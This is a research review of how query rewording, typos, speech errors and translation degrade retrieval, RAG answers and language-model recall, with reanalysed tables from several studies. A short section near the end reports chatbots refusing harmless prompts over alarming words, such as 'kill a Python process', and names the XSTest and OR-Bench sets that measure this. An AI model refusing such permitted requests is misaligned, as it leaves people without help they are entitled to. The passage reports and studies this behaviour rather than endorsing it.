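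Many newer embedding models are adapted from large language models with billions of parameters, and some of them are much less affected by typing errors. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, applied the categories of Penha and colleagues to eight embedding models on four collections. Hagen, Scells and Potthast had revisited the question in 2024 with models that included early ones of this kind, though Li and colleagues consider the test collections in that study relatively small.

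On MS MARCO, a typing error lowered the nDCG@10 of Contriever, a 2022 model, by about 42%, and that of BGE-M3, a 2024 model, by about 17%. The scores of Qwen3, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose models built on large language models, fell by between 6% and 12%. These three also started from higher scores, and with the error they would score roughly 38 to 43 out of 100, compared with about 24 for Contriever.

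A recent release date doesn't guarantee this. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, two models from the second half of 2025 that specialise in searches that require reasoning, lost about 27%.

The newer models had much less of an advantage with other changes. On MS MARCO, replacing a word with a synonym lowered the scores of all eight models by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the whole query lowered them by 13% to 20%. Removing function words lowered them by 3% to 10%.

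The synonym result may overstate the loss from rewording. Li and colleagues chose at random between Penha and colleagues' two synonym methods, and they do not describe checking by hand whether the variants kept their meaning. In the earlier check, about 37% of the WordNet variants and 62% of the others passed. If the same rates apply here, about half of the variants were faulty. One published example turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical but understandable. When a faulty synonym changes the meaning, a good search should return different passages, but the test counts that as a loss. The loss for acceptable synonyms could therefore be well below a quarter.

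Query length also seems to matter. Paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions average 17.6 words, compared with six for MS MARCO queries. Li and colleagues suggest that the other words in a long question make up for a changed one. If so, people who type two or three keywords would be at the greatest risk. However, the collections also differ in subject and type of text, so the effect may not be due to length alone.

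A change of style can also improve the results. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compares the original wording of searches for scientific papers with three other styles. Conversational wording lowered the embedding system's nDCG@10 by 11.6% and semi-technical wording lowered it by 9.9%, but keyword-heavy wording raised it by 3.0%. SPLADE, which uses a neural network to weight words, lost 2.3% with conversational wording but 14.2% with semi-technical wording, so the most harmful style depended on the search method.

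Current losses range from a few per cent to about a quarter of the ranking score, and the best general-purpose models now lose less from a typing error than from a synonym. Li and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, the newest from October 2025.

### When a lower rank loses the answer

The effect of a 10% loss in nDCG@10 on a system's answers depends on how far the relevant passages fall. Suppose each query has one relevant passage, which the search originally ranks first, and the system reads the top five passages. If one in ten of the relevant passages drops out of the top ten, the average score falls by 10% and the system loses a tenth of its answers. If about a quarter of them slip to second place instead, the score falls by almost as much, but the system still reads them all and loses no answers.

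Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured the loss at different depths in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*. They used questions from Google searches and a retriever based on BERT, and gave each word a 20% chance of an error. The questions average 9.2 words, so each had nearly two errors on average, probably more than most people make. In a second test, they put errors only into phrases that the question shared with the right passage, which are typically names. The table shows how often the retrieved passages contained the answer.

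| Passages read | Correct spelling | Errors in random words | Errors in shared phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 67.3% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| Top 20 | 78.2% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
| Top 100 | 85.4% | 76.1% | 68.0% |

Typing errors in random words lowered the score by 17.8 points when the system read five passages and by 9.3 points when it read a hundred. About half of the loss at five passages therefore occurred because the errors pushed the answer further down the list, where the system could still find it by reading more passages. But even the top twenty passages for a mistyped question contained the answer less often than the top five for a correctly spelled one.

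For the newer models, Li and colleagues report the loss in nDCG@10 but not how often the relevant passage dropped out of the top five or twenty, so readers can't tell from their figures how many answers a person would lose. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports one test in which a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, answered from retrieved passages. Its average accuracy stayed about the same when the questions were paraphrased, even though the search ran again for each new wording.

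## Tests of whole systems that separate finding from understanding

A test of a whole system grades the final answer to a question, so it measures what a person would get. If researchers also record what the search returned, they can estimate how much of a loss each stage caused.

### The reworded questions of TREC-9

NIST's assessors wrote 193 variants of 54 questions for TREC-9, the question-answering contest of 2000. Competing systems searched about 979,000 news articles and could submit five ranked answers to each question. Each original question had one to seven variants, and the same assessor judged all the answers to an original question and its variants.

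According to NIST's *Variants*, some systems gave stable results within the sets because they either converted different wordings into a common internal form or stored answers and reused them for similar questions. Other systems had trouble with the question type, as with "How tall is X?" and "X is how tall?" Results also differed when systems retrieved different documents for "Where is your corpus callosum?" and "What part of your body contains the corpus callosum?" The second question about this part of the brain adds "part", "body" and "contains", which can match many unrelated articles.

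NIST's *Proceedings* (2000) reports that the best system answered about 65% of the questions and the next best about 42%. These totals don't show whether a system answered every wording of the same question. Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Question Answering*, examined each set of rewordings for the system they had entered from Syracuse University. Wording made no difference in 25 of the 54 sets, but in most of these the system answered none of the questions, so stable results can mean that a system fails on every wording.

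In the other 29 sets, some wordings did better than others, often for more than one reason. Words present in one version but missing from another explained all the differences in 12 sets and some of them in 7. In 14 sets, the system assigned some wordings a different answer type or none, and in 8 sets extra words led it to a wrong type. In 7 sets, the assessor marked the same answer correct for one wording and incorrect for another, so some of the apparent differences were grading errors.

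Choosing a wrong answer type hurt the system more than identifying none. It answered 44% of questions when it identified the right type, 31% when it identified no type and 15% when it chose a wrong one. It often made this mistake on questions like "Who is Colin Powell?", looking for a person's name when the question called for a description. "Who was Jane Goodall?" has the same form, but the variant "Why is Jane Goodall famous?" avoids the problem, and the system answered it with "for her 28 years of chimpanzee research".

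Diekema and colleagues also counted how many questions passed each stage of the system. The search found a relevant document for 625 questions, and the system selected a paragraph with a possible correct answer for 578, but it answered only 243 correctly. Most failures came after the system had found the text. Systems that relied on the top 50 documents supplied by the organisers were more limited, because those documents held no answer for 130 questions, according to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics*.

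However, these counts cover all the questions, and the stage that fails most often may not be the one that rewording affects most. The Syracuse system used the question's words to fetch documents, choose paragraphs and score possible answers, so a changed word could have caused a failure at any of these steps.

### Dividing a loss

To find out which stage rewording affects, researchers need to compare the stages under both wordings. Let R be the share of questions for which the search finds a passage with the answer, and C the share of those questions that the system then answers correctly. If the system never answers correctly without such a passage, its accuracy is

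A = R × C

Suppose that rewording lowers R from 0.80 to 0.60 and C from 0.90 to 0.87. (These numbers are invented.) The effect of each stage can be calculated by changing one number at a time:

| What gets worse | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 | none |
| Retrieval only | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.540 | 0.180 |
| Reading only | 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.696 | 0.024 |
| Both | 0.60 × 0.87 = 0.522 | 0.198 |

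Retrieval alone accounts for 0.180 of the 0.198 lost, or about 90%. The two losses add up to slightly more than the total because some questions would fail at both stages and so count twice.

A language model can break the assumption behind this calculation by answering from memory. If it correctly answers a share M of the questions whose passage is missing, accuracy becomes

A = R × C + (1 − R) × M

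If M is 0.30 for both wordings, accuracy in the example falls from 0.780 to 0.642. The change in retrieval alone lowers accuracy by 0.120 instead of 0.180, because the model can answer some questions from memory when the search fails.

C can also change when the system reads just as well as before, because it covers only questions for which the search succeeded. If rewording mostly loses passages about obscure subjects, the remaining questions may be easier, which would raise C. A more direct method is to give the system the passages found with the original wording and ask the reworded question. Penha and colleagues similarly gave re-rankers the candidates for the original query.

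Vakulenko and colleagues located errors by changing only the question. They had two completed versions of each follow-up question, one written by a person and one by a model. If the person's version failed, they attributed the error to the search or the reader. If only the model's version failed, they attributed it to the rewriting. By this rule, when they tested the search, 29% of questions failed because of the search and 11% because of the rewriting. When they tested the reader, which had to give the exact reference answer, 55% of questions failed because of the reader and 5% because of the rewriting.

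A question worded well by a person can be harder for a search than a model's version, even though the rule assumes that the person's question is the fairest test of the later stages. The search component put a relevant passage first for the model's "What are good sources in food for melatonin" but failed on the person's "What are good sources of melatonin in food?"

### Five kinds of rewording in RAG systems

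Cao and colleagues scored both retrieval and final answers, so the method above can be applied to their results. They took questions from four collections. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain simple factual questions about named people, places and things, and many of those in PopQA are obscure. MS MARCO and Natural Questions contain real web searches.

For each collection and each kind of rewording, the researchers sampled 5,000 questions. To make questions less formal, harder to read or more polite, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one in three ways. One program added typing errors, with a 20% chance of an error in each word, and another translated questions into Afrikaans and back. The systems searched with one of two embedding models, Contriever or ModernBERT Embed, and passed the top five passages to one of nine language models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families.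 An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer word for word.

The table shows the losses relative to the original scores, averaged over the four collections. The last column also averages over the nine language models.

| Rewording | Recall at 5, Contriever | Recall at 5, ModernBERT | Correct answers, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to read | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Less formal | 21.6% | 11.7% | 12.3% |
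| More polite | 6.9% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Typing errors | 22.2% | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Round-trip translation | 19.0% | 20.1% | 27.6% |

The largest relative drop in recall was 40.41%, for Contriever with informal questions from MS MARCO. Relative drops can mislead when the starting score is low. Contriever's recall fell from about 0.25 to 0.15, or 10 percentage points. Round-trip translation of the PopQA questions caused a smaller relative drop in ModernBERT's recall, about 30%, but a larger absolute one of 19 points, from 0.63 to 0.44.

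The next table breaks down the losses on PopQA for ModernBERT with Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested. The last column shows the loss that the fall in recall would cause if the model read passages equally well under both wordings and answered no questions without a passage.

| Rewording | Answer in the top five passages | Correct answers | Points lost | Points expected from retrieval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
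| Harder to read | 65.2% → 53.6% | 56.2% → 47.1% | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Less formal | 74.1% → 64.0% | 65.8% → 58.7% | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| More polite | 67.4% → 60.2% | 56.3% → 52.1% | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Typing errors | 62.8% → 48.7% | 53.1% → 42.9% | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Round-trip translation | 62.8% → 44.2% | 53.1% → 35.2% | 17.9 | 15.8 |

For every kind of rewording except round-trip translation, worse retrieval would more than account for the whole drop in correct answers. The model probably answered some questions from memory when the search failed, and some of the passages that the search missed were probably for questions the model would have got wrong anyway. There is little sign here that the model misunderstood the reworded questions.

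Retrieval explains a smaller share of the loss on Natural Questions. By the same calculation, it accounts for about three quarters of the loss for round-trip translation and for questions that were harder to read, and at least nine tenths for the other kinds of rewording.

### Checking that retrieval was at fault

Cao and colleagues also tested the language models without retrieval. On PopQA, rewording the questions lowered accuracy by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. Informal wording hardly affected accuracy without retrieval, which suggests that the models understood it and that the search component caused most of the loss.

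The two percentages are drops from different baselines. If the models could find more PopQA answers by searching than they knew from memory, as seems likely, the ratio between the drops is larger in points than in percentages. For example, a 22.53% drop from an accuracy of 0.50 with retrieval is 11.3 points, while a 10.78% drop from 0.25 without it is only 2.7. But in this example the system with retrieval would still be right more often after rewording (0.39 against 0.22), so its greater sensitivity to wording is not a reason to remove the search.

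The percentages are also based on different sets of questions. A model without retrieval mostly answers questions about well-known subjects, and it may have learned those facts in many wordings. Comparing the same questions with and without retrieval would avoid this problem.

Round-trip translation needs more caution because it can change the question. In one published example, "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" becomes "What company is producing HMS Blankey?" The translation drops a letter from the ship's name, but the annotators' rule allowed up to two changed characters in a name, so this could still count as the same question. Under that lenient rule, the annotators accepted 95% of the translated questions from EntityQuestions and 96.7% of those from Natural Questions.

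If translation changed what 5% of the questions in EntityQuestions ask for, those questions could account for up to 5 of the 11 points that Qwen2.5-72B lost with ModernBERT. The annotators checked no questions from PopQA, where translation caused the largest losses. Some of the loss from round-trip translation may therefore come from systems correctly answering a different question, or from failures that no search could have avoided.

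The measured loss also depends on how answers are graded. Exact matches with a reference answer fell by an average of 41.15%, compared with 16.52% for replies that contained one. An exact match fails when a model answers in a full sentence, so much of the larger drop probably reflects a change in the form of the replies. On MS MARCO, the loss from informal wording was 4% when GPT-5-mini graded the answers and 21% under word-for-word matching. On PopQA the two methods gave similar losses, so the division in the table above doesn't depend much on the grading.

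### Passages further down the list

Retrieval losses were smaller in longer lists of results. With typing errors, Contriever's average loss was 22.2% for the top five passages and 12.0% for the top hundred. Cao and colleagues conclude that the right passages mostly moved down the ranking rather than disappearing from it.

This is only partly true for Contriever. Recall is much higher at a hundred passages, so the same loss in points looks smaller as a percentage. In points, the average loss fell by only about a quarter, from 12.8 to 9.5. For ModernBERT it fell from 8.6 to 4.9, which fits the conclusion better.

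Adding a re-ranker to the system gave more direct evidence. On PopQA, it raised recall by an average of 16.56% for reworded questions and 7.40% for the originals, and correct answers by 8.50% and 1.83% respectively. The re-ranker could still identify many of the right passages from the reworded questions, so those questions had kept enough information to find them.

Cao and colleagues also tried *HyDE*, in which a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question and the system searches for real passages similar to it. HyDE improved ModernBERT's recall by an average of 2.61% for the rewordings other than round-trip translation. For translated questions, it lowered recall by 11%, perhaps because the model wrote about the wrong thing when translation had changed a name. It also lowered recall for the original questions by 5.43%. Reworded questions still did worse than the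 originals with either method.

A larger language model helped with some kinds of rewording. On PopQA with ModernBERT, the loss from harder wording fell from 22.35% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 16.25% for the one with 72 billion. The loss from round-trip translation stayed at about 33%, which is consistent with a search problem, since a larger model can't use a passage it never receives.

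The size of these effects also depends on which model rewords the questions. When Llama 3.1 70B rewrote 500 PopQA questions, politeness lowered correct answers by 13.9% and informality by 11.9%, but with GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, informality had the larger effect.

All nine language models date from 2024, and apart from the HyDE tests, the systems searched once with the question exactly as worded. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results, so it does not have to search with the person's exact wording. It could correct a typing error or drop polite phrases first, which should reduce the losses from retrieval. It would still have trouble with a question whose key name had changed, and its queries could vary with the wording of the question.

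### Errors that arise before the system reads the question

The question a system receives may also be worded differently from the one the person asked. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) studied errors from speech recognition, typing and machine translation in 1,190 SQuAD questions. It always supplied the right passage, so it tested only reading.

Three people read the questions aloud for Google's speech recogniser, and three annotators retyped them without being able to see or correct what they typed. The researchers also used Google's translator to turn professional translations of the questions in ten languages back into English. The table shows the F1 scores of BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained more thoroughly.

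| Question received | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Retyped | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Translated from German | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Transcribed from speech | 67.1 | 73.6 |

Retyping did little harm, partly because about half of the retyped questions contained no errors. Speech did the most harm. The recogniser got almost a third of the words wrong, and once turned "Panthers defense players" into "Santa's defense players". The source language of translated questions also mattered, and BERT's score fell to 71.0 for questions translated from Thai.

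BERT and RoBERTa did equally well on the original questions and received the same transcripts, yet BERT lost 17.5 points and RoBERTa 10.8. At least part of BERT's loss was therefore a comprehension failure. Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and adding a question mark to the end of each transcript recovered 6.5 of the points BERT lost. Retraining BERT on questions with artificial speech-recognition errors raised its score to 75.9, recovering half of the loss. In these cases the transcript still contained enough information for a correct answer.

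Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in their written form but not after speech recognition had transcribed them. In 14% of the transcripts, only the punctuation had changed, so the failure was clearly BERT's. But 28% had become meaningless, and 10% had lost a name.

They also examined 100 questions that BERT answered correctly in English but not after translation from Hindi. A native speaker judged that only 30% of the translations were paraphrases with the same correct answer. In 31% the type of question had changed, 12% were ungrammatical or meaningless, and 8% had a damaged name. In another 10%, the translation had reversed who did what. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?", which is about a later event and has a different answer.

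## Language models answering from memory

ParaRel was the first large test of whether language models recall the same fact under different wordings. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It words each kind of fact in several ways and leaves a blank for the model to fill in. A model might have to complete both "Mount Kenya is located in ..." and "Mount Kenya can be found in ...", and it is consistent if it gives the same answer to both, right or wrong. According to Faghih and colleagues' summary, models often gave inconsistent answers. These were models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word and can't decline to answer, whereas the chatbots people now use take whole questions and can say that they don't know.

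A language model answering from memory retrieves no passages, so if it answers one wording of a question and fails on another, it has either failed to recall the fact or declined to answer. Rewording still does some harm, but less than in systems that search, as Cao and colleagues found on PopQA.

### Small changes in accuracy, large changes in answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models that write their answers freely. Four came from OpenAI, and the other nine were Llama and Qwen models that anyone can download. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, did best on obscure facts.

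Two of the study's four question sets test knowledge of facts. SimpleQA (1,129 questions used) asks for short facts that are hard to recall, and TruthfulQA (511) asks about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. The other two, GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152), contain mathematics problems, so a changed grade on these may come from a reasoning error.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase following either a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a requested tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then ran their two automatic checks of meaning. This left about eight paraphrases per question on GSM8K. Four language models graded each answer to a factual question, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed.

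Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate, which is the share of questions whose grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings, reached 23%. For one small model, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, 23.1% of the grades on TruthfulQA changed while accuracy stayed at 16.9%.

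For GPT-4.1, the gains and losses from rewording nearly cancelled out. It answered 38.3% of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Judged by the most common grade, after rewording it no longer correctly answered 11.3% of those questions (about 45), but it did correctly answer 7.2% of the questions it had originally missed (about 46).

Faghih and colleagues also report *accuracy on any wording* (correct at least once) and *accuracy on all wordings* (correct every time).

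| Model and question set | Original wording | Any wording | All wordings | Gap between any and all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 24.2 points |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 32.0 points |

Faghih and colleagues measure what a model knows but can't always recall by counting the questions it answers correctly under at least one wording. They argue that lucky guesses are rare, because a model guessing a capital city would have thousands of cities to choose from. The argument works better for SimpleQA than for TruthfulQA, where answering many of the questions means either accepting or rejecting a popular belief. A model whose answers vary between the two will probably be right at least once in eight attempts.

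Accuracy on all wordings has the opposite weakness, because a single faulty paraphrase can make a question count as failed. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on about 3% of the SimpleQA pairs. If 3% of the paraphrases were faulty and each question had eight, about 22% of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Not every faulty paraphrase would change the answer, but the gaps in the table are probably too large. The mismatch rate is less sensitive to such errors, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the most common grade.

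### Switching between a wrong answer and no answer

A model that answers almost no questions correctly can still have a high mismatch rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model answered 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet 21.8% of its grades changed. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

The published flip rates allow the same calculation for other models. The last two columns of this table divide the changed grades into those that involved a correct answer and those that did not. All figures are percentages of the SimpleQA questions, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

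| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Grade changed | To or from correct | Between wrong and no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 50.0 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 79.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 24.4 | 55.8 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1 | 36.5 | 62.4 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 20.8 |
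| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 3.2 | 95.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The least stable models are those that decline about half of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini almost always answers and Llama 3.1 almost never does, so rewording has little effect on whether either model answers. Llama's mismatch rate of 2.6% is therefore not evidence of a good memory. For GPT-3.5, about three quarters of the changes are between declining and giving a false answer, so the person doesn't get the right answer either way.

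The appendix shows that paraphrasing questions made most models decline to answer more often. GPT-3.5 gave no answer to 54.4% of the original SimpleQA questions and, on average, to 65.1% of the reworded ones. Its correct answers fell from 9.1% to 7.1% of questions, and its wrong answers from 36.5% to 27.8%. About 20% of the answers it gave were correct with either wording, so it did not become more cautious specifically about the facts it didn't know. The appendix combines correct answers that turned into no answer with those that became wrong, so it does not show how often each happened.

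The share with no answer rose from 55.8% to 63.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.7% to 13.9% for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, the changes for these three models were all under two points. Faghih and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that models are nearly as likely to answer as not on far more of the obscure SimpleQA questions, so a slight change in wording is enough to change whether they answer.

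The Qwen 3 models can answer immediately or reason first, and the reasoning might supply a second cue for recall. In the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, reasoning reduced the mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500. But on SimpleQA, the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. The model recalled only about 4% of the SimpleQA answers with or without reasoning, and reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Reasoning also made the model decline more often (on 46.1% of questions instead of 28.0%), which left its responses more evenly divided between wrong answers and no answer.

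### Asking the model to reword the question first

If a model knows a fact but fails to give it under one wording, rewording the question might help. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA by telling each model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand the question better and then give a single answer. The last column of this table, calculated from their results, shows how many of the answers given were correct.

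| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
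| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement for six of the seven models, because the share of correct answers rose. Most of the six, however, mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5 answered another 32% of the questions, and about nine in ten of those extra answers were wrong. For someone who can't check the answer, "I don't know" would usually have been better.

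GPT-4.1 is the exception. Its share of correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong ones, as would be expected if the paraphrases helped it recall facts it had learned. But Faghih and colleagues do not report how many questions they used, so the gain could be due to chance. GPT-4o became more cautious, giving fewer correct answers but making fewer mistakes when it did answer. The instructions also told the models twice to say when they didn't know, so some of these shifts may come from how each model responded to that instruction rather than from the paraphrases.

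### Paraphrases designed to cause errors

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult paraphrases, which Faghih and colleagues did not do. In *Hallucination-R1*, they trained a small language model to reword questions without changing their meaning, so that another model would answer them wrongly. In the first stage of training, they rewarded the rewording model for paraphrases that the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalent to the original, and rewarded it more if those paraphrases differed from its other attempts. In the second stage, they rewarded it only if a small question-answering model also got the paraphrase wrong.

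Yu and colleagues then tested other models on questions those models had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows how often one paraphrase led to a wrong answer, and how often at least one of five did. They counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original question.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, worst of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, worst of five |
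|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was far more stable than the others, and its failures were concentrated on certain questions. If each of the five paraphrases had an independent 9.9% chance of failing, about 41% of the SimpleQuestions items would have had at least one failure, but only 26.0% did. Some facts seem to fail under many wordings, while most don't fail under any of the five. This pattern would be expected if failures mainly affect facts the model has learned poorly, though the study doesn't measure how often each fact occurred in the training texts.

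These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the writer's instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses, unusual word order and archaic language. The instructions may matter as much as the training. With the same instructions and no special training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote paraphrases that made a Qwen model fail on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the trained writer.

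Some paraphrases also changed the question's meaning. Human annotators checked five paraphrases for each of 100 TruthfulQA questions and accepted 83% of the first ones, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% on the full set. The difference could be due to the small sample. If it is real, DeepSeek-V3 accepted faulty paraphrases for about four or five in every hundred questions. These could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate but only a small part of the smallest model's 48.0%.

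For some of the failing questions, Yu and colleagues also compared the probability of the first piece of the correct answer with that of the model's eventual wrong answer at each layer. In the later layers, the balance moved increasingly towards the correct answer with the original wording, but towards the wrong one with the paraphrase. In one case the right answer was "Greek", but one paraphrase led to "English" and another to "film". These are a few selected examples, but they fit the idea that the wording acts as a cue that makes a model more or less likely to produce a fact it has learned.

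### Benchmark scores and rankings

Companies often compare models by their scores on multiple-choice tests, which normally use one fixed wording per question. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six such tests. They kept the answer options the same and asked 34 models to reply with the number of the correct option.

On average, models chose more than one option for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. Most also lost accuracy. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on mixtures of reworded questions, five did about as well and one did better. Judging by the published averages, the typical loss across the six tests was four or five points.

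The ranking of the models hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was above 0.9 on every test. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points could rarely change their order. The result is weaker evidence that the order of two leading models would hold when they are only a point or two apart.

Among the smaller models, the more consistent ones were less accurate, which Lunardi and colleagues found hard to explain. In their table of scores, the six weakest models had almost identical scores on each test, all between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they may have picked the same option number every time. That could explain the pattern, because a model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent even if it can't answer the questions.

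Models may lose accuracy partly because they have memorised the original questions. Popular tests circulate online, and a model that has seen a question in training may recognise its exact wording. Navarro Carranza (2025) raises this possibility in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, after testing two models with 7 billion parameters on 599 school science questions. Each model's accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the other model reworded the questions. Lunardi and colleagues looked for larger losses on older tests, which models have had more time to memorise, but with only six tests the pattern was not statistically significant.

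Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain why models often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing on the original. Their GSM8K results also fit poorly with memorisation. All 13 models did worse on the average paraphrase than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. But when each problem was scored by the most common grade among its paraphrases, most models lost less than two points and one gained. A model that had merely memorised the original should fail on most of the paraphrases, but these models failed on only a few, which may have been harder to understand or may have changed the problem.

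### Refusals set off by alarming words

A chatbot may also refuse a harmless question because of a word it associates with danger. It might refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" but answer "How do I stop a Python process?", although both ask how to end a computer program. XSTest and the newer, larger OR-Bench contain harmless prompts chosen to provoke such refusals. The model may be able to recall the answer under either wording, so its makers would need to change how they train it to recognise dangerous requests. Improving its memory would not help.

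Such refusals are unlikely to explain much of the evidence above. When Lunardi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase their benchmark questions, it refused 31 of them, or about 0.06%, typically because of explicit language. Rewording a question is a different task from answering it, but the low rate suggests that few of the questions in these tests sound alarming. Refusals could be much more common for questions about medicines, weapons or crime.

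### How much of the instability comes from the tests

Researchers disagree about how much these results reflect the models themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. They kept the wording of each question the same and tested seven models with twelve versions of the instructions around it, such as "Select the correct answer based on your understanding", with the options labelled by letters or numbers.

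In one common method, *likelihood scoring*, the model doesn't write an answer. The researchers calculate the probability that it assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its choice. Scored this way on a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 had an accuracy of anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the instructions. With four options, 25% is what guessing would achieve. When the model wrote its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation across the twelve versions fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged answers, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

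Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found that the wording of the answer options can also affect which of two models scores higher. They trained two small English models on the same documents, one in the original wording and the other after round-trip translation through Spanish. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, likelihood scoring put the first model 4.4 points ahead. The researchers then gave each option up to five alternative wordings and scored the option by its most probable wording, which put the second model slightly ahead. On a set of easy science questions, the same change shrank the gap from 2.3 points to 0.1.

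The two models had learned from the same information, so the original gap mostly measured how familiar each was with the wording of the options. For example, the models that Janeiro and colleagues trained tended to assign a higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". A model can assign a low probability to the longer description even when it has learned which test is right for a mineral.

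These are good reasons to distrust tests that rely on likelihood scoring or rigid formats. Navarro Carranza required single-letter answers and acknowledges that some errors seemed to come from this rule. Yu and colleagues scored their PopQA answers by exact match, so the table above leaves out those results.

The criticism applies much less to Faghih and colleagues, who had models answer factual questions in their own words and had the answers graded for meaning. This is essentially the method that Hua and colleagues recommend. Some instability remained even when Hua and colleagues used human graders. The graders assessed answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with all twelve versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, at least one version led to a different grade from the others.

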